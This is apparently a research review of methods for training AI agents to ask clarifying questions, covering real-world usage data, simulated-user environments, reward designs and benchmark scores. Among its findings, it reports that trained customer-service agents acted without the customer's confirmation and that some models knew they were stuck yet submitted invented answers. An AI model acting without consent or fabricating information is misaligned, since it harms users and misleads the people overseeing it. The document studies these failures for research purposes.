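The single call is more informative, because the agent could not have known in advance that nobody would answer. Emami and colleagues report that it preferred to make assumptions, even when resources critical to the task were unavailable. The same model asked far more readily in King and Flanigan's interactive harness. General encouragement to seek feedback seems to have much less effect than an instruction to find out specific missing facts, though the two tests also used different tasks.

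Agents doing research often have a lot to ask about. Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent build benchmarks for testing other agents, where a lower score means a harder and better benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on a benchmark the agent built alone, 83.1 on one built with a single sentence of direction from a person, and 65.9 on one built with detailed instructions and a list of sources. The comparison is rough, because the agent working alone picked a different subject and the person volunteered the direction. Even so, an agent could have gained a great deal by asking a researcher what to build and how.

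### Claude Code with real users

The main evidence against the learning claim comes from real-world use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to the company's summary, reposted by CFA UK. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted on 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users on about 9 per cent.

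Anthropic had Claude sort the stops by reason. The most common, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The others included asking for diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent), asking for missing credentials or access (12 per cent) and seeking approval before an action (11 per cent). An agent in a sandbox with no user has no reason to do any of this.

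Anthropic also gives a possible reason for the habit, writing that "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks". It does not say whether this training uses reinforcement learning, supervised examples or both, or how much of Claude's agentic training takes place with nobody to answer questions. The study therefore shows that an agent with heavy agentic training can ask often when its developer also trains it to ask, but not what effect training without a responsive user would have had alone.

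Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may account for some of the stops. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections, and Claude might have prevented some of these by asking a question at the right time.

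King and Flanigan cite a different figure. In a 2026 study of real coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44 per cent of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the rate depends heavily on what counts as clarification. If Claude Code stopped itself on a tenth of all turns, and 13 per cent of those stops dealt with vague requests, they would make up 1.3 per cent of turns, which is within the 1 to 2 per cent range. Offering a choice between two designs could also count as a clarifying question under one definition and a progress report under another. The studies may also have looked at different products and kinds of user.

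Tests with simulated users offer some further support for the view that agents can find out what they need. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a simulated user that starts with incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's work and then reveals more requirements. Frontier models usually learned most of what the user wanted. Missing information was rarely the only cause of their failures, as they also introduced bugs and lost track of earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. However, this user volunteers corrections, so an agent can do well without asking anything.

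*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a tool-using agent, trained with simulated users, that does ask. When the researchers hid identifiers that a user had stated, the trained agent asked in 76 per cent of cases, and 94 per cent of the gaps closed. Most of the 12.7-point loss in its success rate came instead from the agent not knowing which of the task's requirements was still open. An agent can ask readily and still ask about the wrong thing, and a count of its questions would not reveal this.

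### Other reasons for a low rate

If a released coding agent almost never asks questions, reinforcement learning without a responsive user could be the cause. The agent would behave the same way if the model had seldom asked before that training, or had learned not to ask by imitating a teacher that worked without a user.

The best-understood confound is the prompt. Some harnesses, like Golubev and colleagues', forbid questions, and a benchmark that borrows its prompt from autonomous work can make any model look reluctant to ask. King and Flanigan's results suggest that the prompt can matter more than the choice of model, since GPT-5 mini fixed more bugs in the interactive harness than the larger GPT-5 did in the standard one. To separate what a model has learned from what its prompt tells it, researchers would have to run every version of the model under several prompts, including one that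 mentions the asking tool without recommending it.

Users confound the field data in a similar way, because they choose which jobs to hand over and how closely to watch. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is above 40 per cent. Users who let the agent run this way may write fuller instructions, and a good agent would then ask them less. A developer that trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does, could also end up with an agent that asks less because its users dislike interruptions, even though they were there to answer.

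Comparisons between models of different ages or sizes are hard to interpret because more capable agents need less help. *SWE-Together* (2026) scores seven frontier models on 109 tasks built from real coding sessions, and the better a model did, the less its simulated user had to correct it. A newer model that asks fewer questions than an older one may be failing to ask when it should, or it may have less to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better than Claude Sonnet 3.5 at telling complete bug reports from incomplete ones. We would expect the opposite if more training always eroded judgment about asking. But both models come from a developer that trains its models to ask, and they differ in many other ways.

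Measuring how often an agent asks questions at successive checkpoints of a training run would help to tell these explanations apart. If training without a responsive user suppresses questions, as the incentive argument implies, the rate should decline steadily. The decline should be fastest in a harness where a question ends the episode, slower where it gets a canned reply, and slowest where a simulated user answers. If the prompt or the earlier imitation stage is responsible, the rate should be low from the first checkpoint and stay there.

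Developers could check logs they already keep for the first sign of a change in how often agents ask. In the *LEGO-RL* run, the share of episodes that ended with an explicit finishing command rose from 88.3 to 91.9 per cent. The published tally groups any remaining episodes that stopped on a question with those that crashed or ran out of time.

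## Training with a simulated user

If an agent stops asking questions during training, its developer can add a simulated user to answer them. A language model usually plays this role, because training runs use thousands of episodes, many of them at once, and paying people to reply would be slow and expensive.

### Building the environment

The developer starts with a task that has a complete instruction and hidden automatic tests. Suppose the full instruction for the daily sales report states that a business day runs from midnight to midnight in New York. The developer deletes that sentence, or has a language model rewrite the instruction to keep its purpose but omit some details, and gives the agent the shorter version. A second model, the simulated user, gets the full version and uses it to answer the agent's questions. The developer also adds a tool for asking questions, which returns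 the reply the same way a command returns its output. When the agent finishes, the original tests score the report.

Deleting the sentence lowers *q*, the chance of success without asking, but *s*, the chance of success with an answer, stays about the same because the simulated user can respond. Even a reward based only on the outcome should then favour asking, as long as the penalty for questions is small or zero.

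The developer has to decide how much information the simulated user has. If the simulated user has the solution, the agent may learn to ask for the answer instead of doing the work. If it has only the original instruction, it can't answer some reasonable questions that a real user could. The environment also needs some complete instructions, because an agent trained only on incomplete ones could do well by asking every time.

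### UserVille and PPP

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an environment of this kind called UserVille, which has coding tasks and research tasks. In the coding tasks, the agent reads a project and lists the functions that need editing to fix a bug. Its score is the overlap (F1) between its list and the functions changed in the real fix. In the research tasks, the agent answers hard questions by searching a collection of documents. A language model makes each instruction vague, and the agent can question the simulated user through a tool named `ask_user`.

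Each simulated user also has a preference about how the agent should ask. Some want multiple-choice questions, some want all the questions in one turn, and one wants no questions. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 preferences, trained with 12 and kept the other eight for testing. Each training task appeared 13 times, once in vague form for each of the 12 preferences and once with its original precise instruction. GPT-5-Nano simulated the user, and the agent was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters.

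Their training method, PPP (productive, proactive and personalized), adds three rewards. The task reward depends on whether the agent gets the task right. The proactivity reward depends on how much effort the agent's questions require from the user. A question is low-effort if the full instruction contains the answer, medium-effort if the user cannot or will not answer it, and high-effort if the user would have to find out the answer, for example by reading the code. The agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The personalization reward is another 0.05 for following the user's preference, with deductions for breaking it.

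Read literally, the training formula limits each episode's total score to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the rest of its group. Bonuses can therefore raise only scores below 1, and penalties can lower only scores above 0.

The table gives results on vague instructions, averaged over all 20 preferences. "Questions" is the percentage of episodes that cost the user little effort. "Preferences" is, among episodes with at least one question, the percentage in which the agent followed the user's wishes.

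| Agent | Coding: task | Coding: questions | Coding: preferences | Research: task | Research: questions | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |

The average of the six scores rose from 45.3 before training to 62.0 with PPP, and GPT-5 averaged 40.4. The "task reward only" row does not show the effect of training without a responsive user, because that agent also had a simulated user who answered. Sun and colleagues conclude from this row that training only for task success harms interaction. Preference scores fell by 12 points on coding and 17 on research, which supports their conclusion, but question scores barely changed, falling by about one point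 on coding and rising by two on research.

The score for questions can also depend on whether the agent gets the task right. If the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking a question, the episode counts as high-effort because the user has to find and fix the mistake. The score can therefore improve just because the agent got better at the task.

The counts that Sun and colleagues do report fit the incentive claim. With PPP, the agent asked at least one question on 100 per cent of coding tasks, up from 50 per cent, and on 85 per cent of research tasks, up from 51 per cent. The trained agent asked much less often when the instruction was precise. When the researchers removed the proactivity reward but kept the other two, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to work to answer.

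Agents with nobody to ask scored 44.1 on vague coding tasks and 64.5 on precise ones, which shows how much information the vague instructions left out. The paper's introduction presents the same two figures as the gain from interaction, but its results section makes clear that neither agent could ask. Giving the untrained model an asking tool did not help it on vague tasks, which suggests that a responsive user is only useful to an agent that asks good questions.

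Some of the new behaviour carried over to a harder task. Sun and colleagues gave the agent vague versions of 100 complete bug-fixing jobs, although it had only practised finding the relevant functions. During training, the agent went from asking about 0.1 questions per job to 1.8, and its success rate rose from 29 to about 36 per cent. With only 100 jobs, that gain could be partly luck. On the original, precise bug reports, its success rate fell from 55.8 to about 53 per cent.

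### The lost "yes"

Training with an outcome reward and a responsive user encourages an agent to ask questions whose answers change the outcome, but asking for confirmation usually doesn't change it. In *Not Every User Says It All*, researchers at the University of Notre Dame used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on customer-service tasks, with a simulated customer who answered fully. Some of the tasks came from the retail part of τ²-bench, where the reward checks only whether the final database is correct.

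The researchers then replaced the customer's "yes" with a marker for inaudible speech. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead 18 per cent of the time. After training, it went ahead 78 per cent of the time.

The reward is a good explanation. A simulated customer who has instructions to return a water bottle will agree to return it, so the agent learns almost nothing from the "yes". If the customer agrees 95 per cent of the time, going ahead without a reply succeeds at least that often, while asking again uses up a turn and adds at most 0.05 to the chance of success. The database check gives every failure the same reward of 0, whether the agent returned the wrong bottle or emptied someone's account.

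This compares help-seeking in the same model before and after training, and such comparisons hardly exist for training without a responsive user. But the change it measures is in how the agent behaves when the reply is missing, not in whether it asks for confirmation. The agent had presumably asked, since there was a "yes" to hide. The reply always arrived in training, so the agent may have learned to ask and then act without checking the answer. That would still be dangerous in a real shop, because the agent might act even if the customer hadn't agreed.

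The agents still asked for information they couldn't do without. When the marker hid an order number, an email address or a similar detail, the agent asked for it in 76 per cent of cases (see the previous section). That agent had trained with partly hidden replies, so this result is only loosely comparable with those for the lost "yes". The pattern still makes sense, because an agent may be unable to look up an order without its number but can issue a refund without a "yes".

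A developer could give the agent a reason to wait for confirmation by having the simulated customer sometimes change their mind, and by scoring the episode as a failure if the agent acts anyway. If the customer refused 30 per cent of the time, an agent that went ahead without a reply would fail in those cases, so waiting would be well worth the extra turn.

### Replies that arrive incomplete

Most simulated users answer every question clearly and in full, but real users leave things out. The Notre Dame researchers tested whether training with a less helpful user prepares an agent for this. Telling a simulator to be vaguer can also change the simulated user's knowledge and goals, so they left the simulator unchanged and altered its replies before they reached the agent. Each sentence had a fixed probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 of being replaced by the "inaudible" marker. The simulated user wasn't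 told which sentences the agent had missed.

The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates, in per cent, on τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel and train bookings.

| Trained with | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
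| 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Hiding parts of the customer's replies lowered every agent's success, and training with hidden replies did not help beyond the noise. On τ²-bench, the agent trained on full replies did better than agents trained on partly hidden ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Mixing the three levels of hiding, or raising the level gradually, made no reliable difference either. The agents trained on partly hidden replies did learn to get the customer to say more, 28.7 sentences per dialogue compared with 19.1, in about the same number of turns.

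Asking more often did not measurably improve the agent's success rate on ToolWOZ. The researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the agent should ask the customer to repeat it before making a booking. The agent then asked five times as often after a damaged reply. The success rate rose 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell 1.2 points for the trained one, both within the noise.

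To find out why, they took 150 dialogues at a point where a detail seemed to have gone missing and continued copies of each in different ways. Restoring the customer's original words raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask for a repeat once, at that point, recovered 41 per cent of this gain, but making it ask after every damaged reply recovered only 12 per cent. Telling it which booking fields were missing recovered 14 per cent, so knowing about a gap did not lead the agent to do something useful about it.

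The researchers later found an error in how they had chosen the dialogues. Their script miscounted sentences when several markers appeared in a row, and in 39 of the 150 dialogues no required booking detail was missing. Six more had partly wrong labels. In the 105 unaffected dialogues, asking once recovered 25 per cent of the loss. In the 39 with no missing booking detail, it recovered 94 per cent of a smaller loss, perhaps because the missing words contained search preferences that the customer could easily repeat. The comparison between methods still holds for the full set, but a well-timed question seems to help less with missing booking details than the first figure suggested.

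The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for repairing gaps, with a bonus of 0.1 either for any repair attempt or only for one that recovered a hidden value. Neither bonus changed how often the agent attempted repairs or succeeded at them. The bonus produced a signal that differed from the task reward in fewer than 7 per cent of groups. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so a bonus that all of those attempts receive cancels out. When any repair attempt earned the bonus, 36 per cent of the bonuses went to routine questions at the start of a conversation. The bonus for recovering a hidden value was better targeted but affected even fewer groups.

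These results come from small models in one family, tested with one simulator, and the researchers ran many of the configurations only once. Three runs of a single configuration differed by 6.1 points, which is larger than several of the effects they were looking for. The inaudible marker also gives the agent a hint that something is missing, while a real customer who forgets to mention the date leaves no such sign in the text.

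### Credit for a single turn

Plain GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same advantage, so a good question gets no more credit than the wasted turns around it. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) measured how this affects an agent's questions in a very controlled setting. The agent must work out which item in a shop a customer means. It sees a list of candidates, and in each turn it either asks about one attribute, such as brand or price, or names an item. The reward is 1 for the right item, −1 for the wrong item, and −0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions. A scripted user always answers truthfully.

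The agent has a strong incentive to ask, because with two candidates left, a guess is right half the time and has an expected reward of 0, while a question that separates them leads to a reward of 0.9. Yet an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, playing a shop assistant with no instruction to identify the item, asked no question in 74 per cent of the cases that needed one. Most of the questions it did ask were offers of further help, such as "anything else?" In the development set, 368 opening replies counted as questions, and six of them asked which item the customer meant.

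Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate an ideal questioner. It then asked in exactly the right cases and earned an average reward of 0.938. They continued training it with GRPO in five separate runs. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84 per cent of the cases that needed two or more, and its average reward had fallen to 0.881.

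In another run, the agent kept asking second questions but could still guess one question too early. In one case with eight possible items, it asked about the brand, which left five, and then about the position, which left two. It guessed between those two and was wrong, while the imitation-trained model asked a third question and named the right item.

The incentive favoured second questions throughout, so it can't explain why one run stopped asking them. Noisy credit assignment is a more likely cause. Only about 9 per cent of the training cases needed more than one question. One pass through roughly 11,000 cases also produced at most 66 weight updates, presumably because most groups of attempts scored identically and gave the model nothing to learn from. A few unlucky groups could then have had a large effect. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how bad the failure was. The development-set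 figures for GRPO are what one would get if one run in five never asked at all, but in the test-set figures every run still asks a first question.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged. Each turn, that model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained scorer picks between them. All five runs ended at about 0.940, so reinforcement learning did little more than match imitation. The scorer learned to ask whenever more than one candidate remained. A coding agent has no list of candidates to count, so the method would be much harder to apply to one.

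The Notre Dame researchers tried to give individual turns their own credit in open conversation, with a method they call STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a short hidden note about what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. The training program uses these notes to find turns in different attempts that reached the same situation, and compares what happened next. If attempt *i* lasts $T_i$ turns and earns $R_i$, turn *t* gets the advantage

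$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma_R}, \qquad G_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average of $G$ over the matching turns. The method limits the second term to between −3 and +3, and turns with no match get only the first term, which is ordinary GRPO.

The researchers illustrate this with three attempts at a restaurant booking in which the agent hasn't been told the day. In two, the agent asks for it and succeeds. In the third, it books without asking and fails. The three belong to a larger group in which half the attempts succeed, so GRPO gives every turn of a successful attempt a score of +1 and every turn of a failed one −1. STAGPO lowers the score of the turn where the agent booked without the day to −2.09, and raises the scores of the two turns where it asked to an average of about +1.54.

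They compared STAGPO with two other methods built for agents that talk to users. UserRL (Qian and colleagues, 2025) is a set of environments with simulated users for testing different ways of shaping the reward. InfoPO (Kong and colleagues, 2026) credits each turn according to the information it gains. The table gives the 2-billion-parameter model's success rates on ToolWOZ when each agent was tested with the same kind of user it trained with.

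| Method | Full replies | 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| UserRL | 76.5 | 57.9 |
| InfoPO | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| STAGPO | 82.3 | 76.8 |

InfoPO did best when the user's replies arrived intact, and STAGPO did best when they didn't. UserRL's poor result may understate how well it works, because here it started from 33 example dialogues, while its original recipe used about 5,000 from a stronger model. STAGPO also depends on those 33 examples. Without them it scored 67.1 with hidden replies, below plain GRPO. The notes did not help by themselves, since GRPO with notes but no comparison of turns scored 60.1. The reward still ignores confirmation, so these scores don't show whether better credit assignment restores the habit of waiting for a "yes".

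### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. They combined measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index of similarity to real people, from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2, worse than most of the general-purpose models.

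The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave most of their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success. Averaged across levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-5.1 as the user differed from its rate with people by 17 points. With GPT-4o, the difference was about 10 points, not much more than the 8-point difference between groups of people.

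These faults could make an agent ask too little or too much. A user who gives everything at the start leaves little to ask about, so training would reward questions too rarely. A user who answers every question at once and never gets annoyed makes asking seem less of a burden than it is. UserVille avoids the first problem by controlling what the opening instruction contains, and addresses the second by penalizing the agent for the user's effort. But a language model rates how much effort a question took, and Sun and colleagues did not check those ratings against real users.

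To check whether the agent had merely learned the habits of GPT-5-Nano, the researchers also tested it with four other models as the user. Its task score on coding stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, and its score for questions stayed between 74.9 and 89.5. This suggests that the agent can handle a change of simulator, but all the simulators could be too patient in the same way. The people in the τ-bench study were also following written instructions, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from both.

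The checks at the end of an episode have a similar weakness. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, explains that τ-bench requires the final database to match the single correct outcome exactly and the agent's messages to contain certain strings. Zhou and colleagues found that this score was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversation. An agent could therefore become more tiresome to deal with, or stop waiting for permission, while its reward kept rising.

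User simulators may improve. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained DITTO, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate people. A judge critiques each attempt, the model tries again with that feedback, and GRPO trains the model on both attempts. On one benchmark of user simulation, DITTO scored 0.93 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58. On another, they scored 0.71 and 0.54. These benchmarks do not test whether an agent trained against such a simulator asks real people better questions.

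### Telling the model whether anyone will answer

Training with simulated users takes more compute than training without them, because a second model has to run throughout each conversation. Developers also want agents that can work alone overnight. One option is to train in both kinds of environment and state in the prompt whether a user is available. The model could then learn to ask questions when someone will answer and otherwise make a sensible assumption.

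By the break-even shares calculated earlier, the statement that someone will answer would need to be true in only 10 per cent of episodes if the others return a canned reply, and in about 47 per cent if an unanswered question ends the episode.

UserVille contains a small version of this idea, because one of its simulated users wants no questions and the agent earns a reward for not asking any. However, that user could still reply, and the published averages don't show how the agent behaved with each kind of user.

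*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a related test, in which researchers gave a model a numerical penalty for each clarifying question and checked whether it adjusted. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, adjusted only after training. Gemini 2.5, with no such training, asked more questions as the stated penalty rose. So adding a statement about the user to a finished model's prompt may not have the intended effect, and the model may first need training to respond to such statements.

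A direct test would train one model with accurate statements about whether a user is present, and a second on the same tasks without those statements. Both would then get underspecified tasks with a responsive user, under three prompts: one stating that a user is available, one stating that nobody is, and one that doesn't mention it. The third matters most in practice, because many products will never include such a statement, and the training method doesn't determine whether the model would then ask for help or proceed without asking.

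## Rewarding useful questions

When training uses a simulated user and an outcome reward, a good question is rewarded only through the final result. Developers can also reward the question itself with a shaped reward, which is extra reward for useful behaviour along the way. This can reinforce a good question even if the episode later fails its tests. Developers then have to define what makes a question useful and decide how to reward an agent that rightly asks nothing.

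### Tasks that need questions

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 300 tasks. Half are software jobs adapted from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of bug reports and feature requests from large codebases. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions that an agent answers by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. Annotators removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42 per cent of the resulting problems are missing values, 36 per cent ambiguous requests and 22 per cent contradictions. For example, one query must filter for "overcrowded" schools, a term the database doesn't define, and another must find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

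Each gap had to affect the result, and the agent had to be unable to find or guess the answer. This rule excluded common defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, which an experienced programmer would guess. Many gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 per cent of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description.

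The `ask_human` tool uses a fixed copy of Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97 per cent of the questions that Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91 per cent of the relevant ones. The tool is stricter than most people would be. A question about two gaps gets the answer to only one of them, and a question that is too broad gets no answer. The benchmark may therefore count some poorly phrased questions as poor judgement.

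Precision is the share of an agent's questions that hit a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions uncover. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This mean is low whenever precision or recall is low. An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

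### What released models scored

Trinh and colleagues ran each model with the missing information restored, and again without that information but with the asking tool available. The pass rates below are percentages for three attempts per task, where a task conventionally counts as passed if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Passed, full information | Passed, with asking tool | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
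|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
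| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 29.9 |

Some figures in the paper's text differ slightly from its table. The best results with the asking tool are 38 per cent on SQL and 12 per cent on software in the text, but 39.3 and 9.4 per cent in the table. The average Ask-F1 is 40.5 and 37.4 per cent in the text, but the table's rows average 39.1 and 35.0 per cent. The drop from full information is far larger than any of these discrepancies.

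Some models asked too few questions to have much chance of filling every gap. Each task has at least three gaps and each question can fill only one, but GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 1.0 question per SQL task and 1.5 per software task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.5 questions per SQL task and 4.7 per software task, slightly more than the average number of gaps. On software tasks, however, only about a quarter of its questions addressed a gap.

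Noticing a gap also did not always lead the model to ask about it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort failed attempts by cause. In nine of 20 SQL failures where Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It had no tool for asking questions in those runs, but when it had one, it did the same in eight of 20. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the abstention results.

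A longer table includes newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 32 per cent of the software tasks and uncovered 55 per cent of the gaps in them, while GPT-5.4 passed 1 per cent and uncovered 27 per cent. Outsiders can't tell which part of the training produced this large improvement from one release to the next. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

### Paying for each gap found

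Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on the other 30, with separate runs for SQL and software. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. If an episode uncovers *h* of the task's *k* gaps and includes *m* questions that are irrelevant or repeat a gap already filled, the reward is

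$$R = 0.3h - 0.1m + \frac{h}{k}$$

The shaped reward gives no credit for passing the tests. An outcome reward would teach this model very little, because missing a single gap fails the task and nearly every attempt would score 0. The shaped reward distinguishes an attempt that finds two gaps from one that finds none. The failed repair bonus in the Notre Dame experiments seldom separated attempts in this way.

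With four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss loses 0.1. If *p* is the chance that a question hits a new gap, the expected reward for asking is

$$0.55p - 0.1(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is above about 15 per cent. The threshold is 14 per cent with three gaps and 17 per cent with five. In the longer table, the lowest precision of any model in either domain is 17 per cent, so this reward would push most released models to ask more. (That is only approximate, because repeated questions can count as hits in the precision score.)

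Ask-F1 is more demanding than the training reward. If no two questions hit the same gap, *n* questions with *h* hits score 2*h*/(*n* + *k*), so one more question raises the expected score only if its chance of a hit is more than half the current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 80 per cent should ask only when it has more than a 40 per cent chance of a hit, but the training reward encourages it to ask at 15 per cent. The two thresholds are equal when Ask-F1 is about 31 per cent. Above that, the training reward encourages some questions that lower the agent's expected score.

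Trinh and colleagues put a condition, which they call a gate, on the last term in the reward. An agent that uncovers at least one gap receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it uncovered, and an agent that uncovers none receives zero. The gate changes nothing, because the share is already zero when the agent uncovers no gaps, although they say it prevents the model from learning to avoid questions. An agent that never asks earns 0 with or without the gate, and an agent that asks one irrelevant question earns −0.1. The incentive to ask comes from the size of the reward for uncovering a gap. If less than 15 per cent of a model's questions uncover a new gap at the start of training, this reward would teach it to ask fewer.

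After training, precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on the held-out tasks in both domains. The paper plots the gains without stating their size. With 30 test tasks per domain, a pass rate of about 20 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a small rise would be weak evidence of improvement.

The experiment also barely tests whether a model holds back unnecessary questions. A model can lose precision by asking about things that aren't gaps, but every task in training and testing needed at least three questions, so a model that learned to ask about four questions whatever the task would do well. The formula can't score a complete task, because *k* would be zero. Trinh and colleagues had the complete original of every task, so they could easily have counted how many questions the trained model asked on those.

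### Paying for silence as well

A reward can also include a payment for rightly going ahead. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, designed one for a simulated household robot. The robot helps a simulated person over several days, and each hour it has to infer what the person is trying to do and what help they need. It can ask about the person's goal, about the specific help, or about neither. If it asks, the person always gives the correct answer. The reward for each decision depends on whether the robot's own inference was right, with *c* as the penalty for a question:

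| | Inference was right | Inference was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks first | −*c* | 1 − *c* |

Let *p* be the chance that the inference is wrong. Asking is worth *p* − *c* on average, and acting is worth 1 − 2*p*, so asking pays when

$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}$$

With *c* = 0.1, the robot should ask only if it has at least a 37 per cent chance of being wrong. The threshold is this high because PACT's reward gives the robot −0.1 for an unnecessary question, as if its help had been worthless, even though it still goes on to give the right help. A reward based on results would give it 1 − *c*, or 0.9, in that case, and asking would be worthwhile whenever its chance of being wrong exceeded 5 per cent. If −1 accurately reflects how bad wrong help is, the robot will interrupt people less than they would want. An unsure agent still has a reason to ask, because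 an unneeded question is penalised far less than a wrong action.

The reward also requires knowing whether the question was necessary. In the simulation, a judge compares the robot's inference with the person's hidden goal. For a coding agent, the developer would have to let the agent continue without an answer, probably several times, and see whether it succeeded. HiL-Bench avoids this by listing the gaps in advance.

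He and colleagues compared this method with several others, including a classifier trained to ask when the chance of a mistake exceeded the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. Both learned methods were highly accurate, and both tended to ask less once the robot had some history to work from. A model prompted with two worked examples was also accurate but asked most often. The two learned methods used different break-even rules but gave similar results, so the exact threshold may matter less than having one.

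Their measure of efficiency, Clarification Utility, is accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.5. One more question raises the score only if it increases the chance of giving the right help by more than the current score, which is a large penalty for a brief interruption. He and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every question equally is a simplification.

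In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems. They made the incomplete ones by deleting a sentence containing a necessary number from school maths problems and checking that the problems had become unsolvable. Their method, GRIL, trains a model to reply "insufficient information" to an incomplete problem. The environment then supplies the deleted sentence and the model tries again. This is only partly a test of asking, because the model doesn't have to say what is missing, but it goes further than the abstention experiments because the model gets an answer and has to use it.

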